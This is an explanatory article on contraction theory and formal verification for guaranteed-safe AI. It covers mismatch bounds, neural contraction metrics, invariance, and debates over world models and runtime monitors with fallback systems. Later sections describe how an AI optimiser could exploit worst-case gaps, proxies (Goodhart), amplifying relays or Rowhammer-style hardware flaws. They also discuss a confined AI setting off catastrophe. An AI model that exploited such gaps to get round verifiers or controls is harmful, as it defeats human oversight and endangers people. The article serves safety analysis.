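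Suppose x₁ changes at the rate −2x₁ + x₁x₂, both variables are between −1 and 1, and the model predicts that both are zero. The Jacobian's first row is (−2 + x₂, x₁), and the sum of its entries can be as high as −1 + 1 = 0. The new method keeps x₂ at zero while x₁ changes, so the first entry is exactly −2 and the sum is at most −1. Bullo and colleagues report that the method gave much tighter limits on the motion of a simulated robot arm.

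### Searching for a metric

Interval arithmetic can check a metric, but someone has to find one first. If the metric is a constant matrix M, the condition is

JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2cM

For a fixed rate c, this is a *linear matrix inequality*. The unknown M appears only to the first power, so any average of two valid matrices is also valid. The problem is therefore convex, and standard programs solve such problems reliably. If every Jacobian in the region is an average of a few known matrices, M only has to satisfy the inequality for those few.

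The metric has only 55 unknown entries for ten variables and 5,050 for a hundred. The number of inequalities can grow much faster, to 2ᵏ if k entries of the Jacobian vary independently.

Sometimes no constant M works, but a metric that varies with the state does. If the entries of M and the system's equations are polynomials, the condition is that a certain polynomial is never negative. A computer can prove this by writing the polynomial as a *sum of squares*. For example, x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, which can't be negative. Finding the squares again means solving a linear matrix inequality, but according to Tsukamoto and colleagues, the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Equations with sines and cosines need an extra step, such as treating the sine and cosine of an angle as two variables whose squares add up to 1.

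### Learning a metric

A neural network can represent a metric that is not restricted to polynomials. It maps each state to a matrix M whose form guarantees positive lengths. Training penalises the network at sampled states where the contraction condition fails.

Preciado (2026) stresses in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that a small penalty does not prove contraction, because the condition can fail between the samples. If the condition is written as h(x) ≤ 0, a proof needs a limit on how quickly h can change. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within τ of a grid point. Then the condition holds at every state if h is at most −Lτ at each grid point.

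Suppose each variable ranges from −1 to 1, L is 10, and h never exceeds −0.1. By Preciado's formula, a grid of about 20,000 points is enough for two variables. Three variables need about 5.4 million points and six need about 220 trillion. When the check fails at some points, the program adds them to the training data and tries again. A failure doesn't always mean the metric is wrong, since h might be negative everywhere but too close to zero for the grid to confirm it.

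Preciado's program also rounds every calculated bound in the unfavourable direction, so that rounding errors can't turn a failure into a proof. Constant metrics, rather than neural ones, were enough for the polynomial test problem and for the smallest region in a physical example.

Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid the grid by using interval bounds during training, so the network learns a metric for which the bounds are tight enough to prove contraction. For a quadrotor drone model with ten state variables, they trained a controller and a metric in less than ten minutes, excluding compilation, and obtained a ten-dimensional region in which the controlled model provably contracts.

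### Neural networks in feedback loops

When a neural network is part of a loop, an engineer may need only a bound on the loop's incremental gain. The most precise test includes every neuron, and Bullo and colleagues say it is practical only up to a few thousand neurons. The small-gain test replaces the network with a single number, its largest amplification, so it ignores how the network interacts with the rest of the loop.

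Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, developed a test between the two. It summarises most of the network but keeps part of that interaction, and the size of its main calculation depends only on the last two layers. They tried all three tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The loop contained a one-variable system, an uncertain component and a network with 50 neurons per layer. These are the best bounds each test gave on the incremental gain, where lower is better:

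| Layers | Neurons | Full test | New test | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| 80 | 4,000 | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| 5,000 | 250,000 | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |

Another example was a simulated spacecraft docking with a second one. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adjusted a standard controller's commands, and the thrust could be wrong by up to 5%. The full test gave a bound of 1.15, the new test 1.23 and the small-gain test 1.79.

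This kind of gain compares sums of squares over time, so it is awkward to use for a safety margin, which must hold at every moment. Suppose two identical spacecraft start in the same state, and their thrust differs by 0.1 newtons in every one-second step for an hour. The square root of the sum of the squared differences is 0.1 × √3,600 = 6. A gain of 1.15 keeps the root-mean-square difference between their states below 0.115, but by itself it would allow a difference of 6.9 at a single moment.

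Other networks are dynamical systems themselves, because their state feeds back into them. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derived sharper matrix inequalities for when such networks contract. The idea is visible with one neuron:

rate of change of x = −x + Ψ(w·x)

Here w is the strength of the feedback and Ψ is the *activation function*, which limits or reshapes the neuron's response. The Jacobian is −1 + s·w, where s is the slope of Ψ. Common activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so the neuron contracts whenever w is below 1, including w = −5. Some earlier conditions allowed slopes from −1 to 1, which excluded w = −5 because a slope of −1 would make the Jacobian −1 + (−1)(−5) = 4. Gokhale and colleagues used the larger set of permitted weights to build image classifiers with competitive accuracy and fewer parameters.

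The result for w = −5 holds only in continuous time, so a simulation of this neuron needs its own proof. If the simulation takes steps of 0.5 and uses the rate of change at the start of each step, a difference can double at every step.

### Staying in the region

A contraction proof for a region is useful only while the system stays there. In the one-variable example, the Jacobian x² − 2x doesn't contain u, so the interval calculation gives the same result for every constant input. The behaviour depends strongly on u:

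- With u = 0.5, x rises at a rate of 0.29 when it is at 0.5 and falls at a rate of 0.17 when it is at 1. No trajectory can leave the region.
- With u = 0, every trajectory sinks below 0.5 and approaches zero, where the contraction rate falls to zero.
- With u = −0.1, every trajectory passes zero and goes to minus infinity in finite time. Below zero the Jacobian is positive, so differences grow.

A region is *forward invariant* if no trajectory leaves it, and this requires a separate proof. One method is to show that the system moves inwards everywhere on the region's edge. The real system has to stay inside too. It does when u = 0.5 and the mismatch is at most 0.1, because the inward speed is at least 0.17 at both ends. A mismatch of 0.2 could push it out past 1.

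Harapanahalli and colleagues use a definition that does not require forward invariance, so their drone result needs a separate proof of forward invariance before it can support a claim about all future times. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves invariance first and then contraction inside the invariant region.

When the metric varies with the state, the proof also follows the curve of states between two trajectories. Preciado notes that every point of this curve must remain in the region, so keeping only the two trajectories inside may not be enough. A convex, forward-invariant region guarantees that the whole curve stays inside.

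Invariance can also fail because a controller acts on wrong information. Many proofs assume that the controller knows the full state, but in practice it works from an observer's estimate. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the controller and observer can be designed separately under certain conditions. If the system contracts when the controller knows the state, and the observer also contracts, the combined system converges exponentially to a single resting state. But estimation errors can push the system further from its planned path before it settles.

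Chang, Shakeri and Mesbahi (2026), in *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis*, plan a vehicle's path together with limits on its distance from the path and on the estimation error. Their conditions keep both within these limits despite bounded disturbances and sensor noise. The conditions rely on an upper bound on how strongly the nonlinear terms respond to differences. Chang et al. estimate this bound by sampling, so the guarantee may not hold if the samples miss the strongest response.

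### Where the mismatch bound comes from

The limit on the mismatch raises the same problem, though physics sometimes supplies the limit. Suppose no water in the tank described earlier can be hotter than 66 °C, the average stays above 56 °C, and the pipe can carry at most a fortieth of the tank per minute. The mismatch from layering then never exceeds the quarter of a degree per minute in the shower example. This limit holds for every pattern of use, but not if the thermostat fails or the model omits something else, such as a leaking valve.

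Measurements alone can't provide such a limit. Suppose engineers measure the mismatch at intervals of 0.01 along a variable that runs from 0 to 1, and get 0.001 every time. A mismatch that spikes to 5 between two measurements would give the same data.

Assuming a maximum rate of change for the mismatch limits the size of any spike between measurements. If the mismatch changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it can't exceed 0.006 anywhere, because every point is within 0.005 of a measurement. If it can change by 100 per unit, the limit is 0.501. The data can't establish which rate is right, because the mismatch could change fastest between two measurements. Each extra variable multiplies the number of measurements needed at the same spacing by about 100.

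Random sampling supports only a statistical claim. If 1,000 independently chosen states all have a mismatch below some limit, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of states chosen in the same way exceed that limit. But the real system may spend much of its time in those states, especially if an optimising controller steers it there.

*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems Within Prescribed Safe Sets* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) combines data with a smoothness assumption to handle systems whose response to the controller is known but whose uncontrolled motion is not. The controller must keep the state inside a safe set and make the system incrementally ISS.

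They achieve both by changing coordinates so that the edge of the safe set is infinitely far away. If the safe set runs from −1 to 1, for example, the new coordinate could be x/(1 − x²), which is about 4.7 at x = 0.9 and about 50 at x = 0.99. A controller that keeps this coordinate finite also keeps x inside the safe set. The proof requires the controller to be able to push the state in every direction, which many machines can't do.

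In two simulated examples, the unknown motion was learned from 1,500 noisy samples. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its uncertainty, gave limits on the size and slope of the remaining error. The slope limit is needed to show that the controlled real system itself converges, while the size limit is enough to bound how far that system deviates from a contracting model. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.998 over the noise in the samples, so up to about one data set in 500 could produce wrong limits.

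In the first example, the complete design took 19 seconds. An earlier method that trains a neural controller took about 21 minutes, and its stability conditions failed on about a third of the test samples.

The 0.998 also depends on a bound on how large and how uneven the unknown function can be. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated this bound from the simulation model, which contains the function that the method is supposed to learn. They repeated the learning step on 200 independent data sets and, because they knew the true function, could check that the error never exceeded its limits. An engineer with a real machine would have to justify the bound another way, for instance from its physics.

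## When does a bounded difference still allow serious harm?

A bound on the deviation limits how far the real state can be from the predicted one, but it doesn't determine how much harm that distance does. A surgical robot whose blade stays exactly 1 millimetre off its planned path can cut an artery, even though the error doesn't grow. Ueda's oscillator does amplify tiny errors, but nothing breaks if its spring can withstand every stretch the weight can cause.

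A bounded difference can still allow serious harm in four situations. The harm may lie in variables that the model omits, or it may increase sharply at a threshold. The measure of distance may give the dangerous variable too little weight. Or someone may look for the worst difference within the bound.

### Harm in the omitted variables

Suppose a 1,000-litre tank of drinking water contains a disinfectant that is toxic above 4 milligrams per litre. A model predicts the average concentration exactly, at 1 milligram per litre. But the disinfectant enters next to one of the outlets, and the 10 litres around that outlet contain 50 milligrams per litre. The other 990 litres contain about 0.5, so the average is 1. Anyone who drinks from that outlet gets water with more than 12 times the toxic limit.

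One remedy is to add the concentration at the outlet to the model, which then also has to describe how the water mixes. Another is to use a physical limit. There are 1,000 milligrams of disinfectant in total, so no 10 litres can contain more than 100 milligrams per litre, but that limit is too high to help. The operator can get a better limit by changing the design to dilute the disinfectant to 3 milligrams per litre before it enters the tank. Mixing can't make any part of the water stronger than the strongest liquid that went in, so every outlet is then safe however badly the water mixes.

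The model also needs the right limit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

### Harm that jumps at a threshold

If a flood wall is 3 metres high and a model predicts a peak water level of 2.95 metres, with an error of at most 0.1 metres, the real peak could be as high as 3.05 metres. Even though the error is small, water could go over the wall and flood the town.

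The answer is a safety margin, as in the earlier argument about unsafe sets. Margins cost money, and *The Singapore Consensus* cites the need for large ones as a reason to develop more precise ways of measuring AI risks. A margin also protects only against known thresholds. If a weak section of the wall gives way at 2.7 metres, staying some margin below 3 metres may not be enough.

### Distances that hide the dangerous variable

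Engineers often choose a measure of distance because it makes a contraction proof work, and it may be a poor measure of danger. Suppose the distance between a chemical reactor's actual and predicted states is the larger of the temperature difference in degrees and 0.01 times the pressure difference in kilopascals. A bound of 2 then keeps the temperature within 2 degrees of the prediction, but it allows the pressure to differ from the prediction by up to 200 kilopascals, about twice atmospheric pressure.

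The engineer should therefore convert the bound into units of the harmful quantity before relying on it. If that quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, a deviation of b changes it by at most L × b. Here L is 100 kilopascals, so if the vessel can withstand only 50 kilopascals more than predicted, b must be at most 0.5. To meet that limit, the engineer has to reduce the mismatch or find a metric that gives pressure more weight.

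This conversion can fail when the weights vary with the state. Koo and colleagues require the weights to stay between two positive constants. If the weight on some difference can approach zero, a small distance in the metric may correspond to an arbitrarily large one in ordinary units.

In their simulation of the system with two stable resting states, the weighted distance between copies fell from the start, while the ordinary distance rose before it fell. They started pairs of copies at about −0.58 and 0.58, gave both copies in each pair the same noise, and averaged 5,000 runs.

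### When someone looks for the worst case

Suppose a model of a power grid ignores errors of 0.01 megawatts at each of 10,000 sites. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the total is typically about 1 megawatt. If an attacker controls the sites and gives every error the same sign, the total is 100 megawatts, even though no single site exceeds its permitted error.

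An AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal can have the same effect without any harmful intent. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A simple proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it. They conclude that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

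Worst-case bounds such as δ/c hold even if an adversary chooses the mismatch, as long as the adversary cannot raise it above δ or push the state out of the region that the proof covers.

Guarantees about averages are much weaker against an optimiser, which can change how much time the system spends in each state. For example, differences might grow exponentially at rate 1 in some states and shrink at rate 1 in the others. If the system normally spends a fifth of its time in the first group, its Lyapunov exponent in normal operation is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so differences die out in the long run. But a controller that holds the system in the first group for 10 units of time makes a difference grow about 22,000-fold.

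An optimiser can also exploit random noise. In the earlier example where noise multiplies a difference by random factors, the difference shrinks to zero in almost every run, but Koo and colleagues note that this kind of long-run convergence does not limit how large the difference can get first. In about one run in 250, it grows at least a thousandfold at some point. An agent that can start 1,000 independent runs has a 98% chance of getting at least one with that much growth.

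Koo and colleagues also give the condition for the distance between two copies to shrink steadily with probability 1, not just on average. The noise must not affect the distance, because otherwise a large enough push in the wrong direction would increase it. Noise that moves both copies by the same amount meets this condition if the distance comes from a fixed norm.

The contraction that shared noise produces in the system with two stable resting states does not meet this requirement. Under random noise, copies that start 2 apart have at least a 99% probability of being within 0.1 of each other after about 35 units of time. But an adversary that chooses the shared signal can hold it at zero, and copies on opposite sides of zero then stay apart forever. Even under random noise, the earlier bound for a copy that receives an extra push allows the two copies to be far apart some of the time.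 An agent that chooses when to act can wait for one of those moments.

### Devices that amplify a signal

An optimiser can also use a device that turns a small signal into a large effect. A relay that needs half a watt can start a 50-kilowatt pump, which uses 100,000 times as much power. If a model leaves out the relay, the signal looks negligible. Software triggers, such as the single field in CrowdStrike's rule, can have a similar effect.

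Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have been hacked through the physical properties of their hardware. A well-known attack of this kind is Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that treats memory as perfect bits leaves out the electric charge that stores them. Ordinary programs rarely disturb that charge enough to flip a bit, but the attacker chooses an access pattern that does.

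Chaos also amplifies small signals, but it is hard to direct toward a chosen outcome. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply such limits to a familiar story in which a confined AI makes one remark that sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe. They argue that no intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

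Repeated corrections make chaotic systems easier to control. A player who could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce would be off by only half a millimetre at the next. Heninger and Johnson give the example of cloud seeding, which can partly control the weather if people adjust it daily. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that fast vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, upright and predictable. An agent could also avoid chaotic systems and use relays, which respond the same way every time.

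A designer can find every amplifying device within the AI's reach and cap its effect, as the payment program described earlier does. This works only for devices the designer knows about.

### Can anyone build the world models?

All these remedies require a model that includes the right outlets, thresholds and devices. An engineer can probably build one for a water tank, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one for an AI system that acts among people, markets and living things.

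Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can be rigorous about some things and loose about others. It could describe a car's sensors precisely and human behaviour only loosely. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one. This avoids the need to predict what people will do, but the set can't be too large. If other drivers may do anything, one may swerve into the car, so no way of driving on a busy road is provably safe. Assuming that they stay in their lanes may make a proof possible, but the proof then doesn't cover a driver who swerves.

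Chaos is a more basic objection. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that a coarse model can still work when the statistics of the chaotic part are predictable. When those statistics change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started, they think no coarse model is good enough. They suspect this is true of parts of the human brain. They concede that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables, and that engineers can sometimes design it out or control it.

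Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. One is that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. In the Lorenz equations, this would mean widening the predicted range of x to about −20 to 20. The verifier could still prove that x stays below 25, but not that it stays below 15.

They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner can choose a predictable route. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the same point about good plans in general. A verifier, however, has to bound every relevant side effect of the plans it approves, including effects on things the planner never needed to predict. It can reject any plan it can't check,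 but if it rejects most useful plans, people will be tempted to do without it.

Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write down a model, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification on its landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions and an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

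Biology is harder still. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise said that the required models were far beyond the state of the art. He favoured using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

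According to a comment published with Dickson's essay, the essay disputes a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That requires a proof about a screening program and no simulation of the body. The objection is only partly fair, because another of their examples is an AI that judges whether the risk from any given sequence is acceptably low. The proof for listed pathogens is much easier to obtain, but an attacker can look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

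Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote Dalrymple's paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. Another commenter agreed that this could protect a program from attack, but doubted that it could protect the rest of the world from the program. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and the proof would need to include a description of that bug to rule this out.

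A third commenter observed that engineers usually lack a complete account of how small-scale physics affects their machines, so they overbuild the machines to damp whatever they can't model. A strongly contracting design also damps mismatch, and its proof requires a limit on the omitted effects but no description of them. But a designer can add damping to a machine much more easily than to a market or an epidemic.

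### A narrower target and a running check

Since then, the best-known programme in this area has moved towards systems that are easier to model. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the programme's tools would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. He cited faster AI progress than expected and the quicker feedback available in information technology. A firewall avoids most of the critics' objections to world models because it is meant to handle data in precisely defined ways, though Dalrymple did not say that the critics were right.

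Faster proofs still need good assumptions. In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, the specifications and assumptions become what people most need to check. She also lists as unsolved a problem Dickson had raised, that the user of a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system actually in use.

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants to keep checking the model while the AI is running. If observations stop matching the model's predictions, a simpler backup system takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off may be dangerous, since a moving car still needs a driver, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal, so that each proof has to cover less time.

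How much an alarm helps depends on how fast differences grow. At a growth rate of 0.1 per second, an alarm that sounds when the deviation reaches 0.01 leaves about 46 seconds before it reaches 1, which may be enough time to stop a car. The alarm doesn't help if the AI's signal has already closed a relay, or if the toxic water is at an outlet without a sensor.
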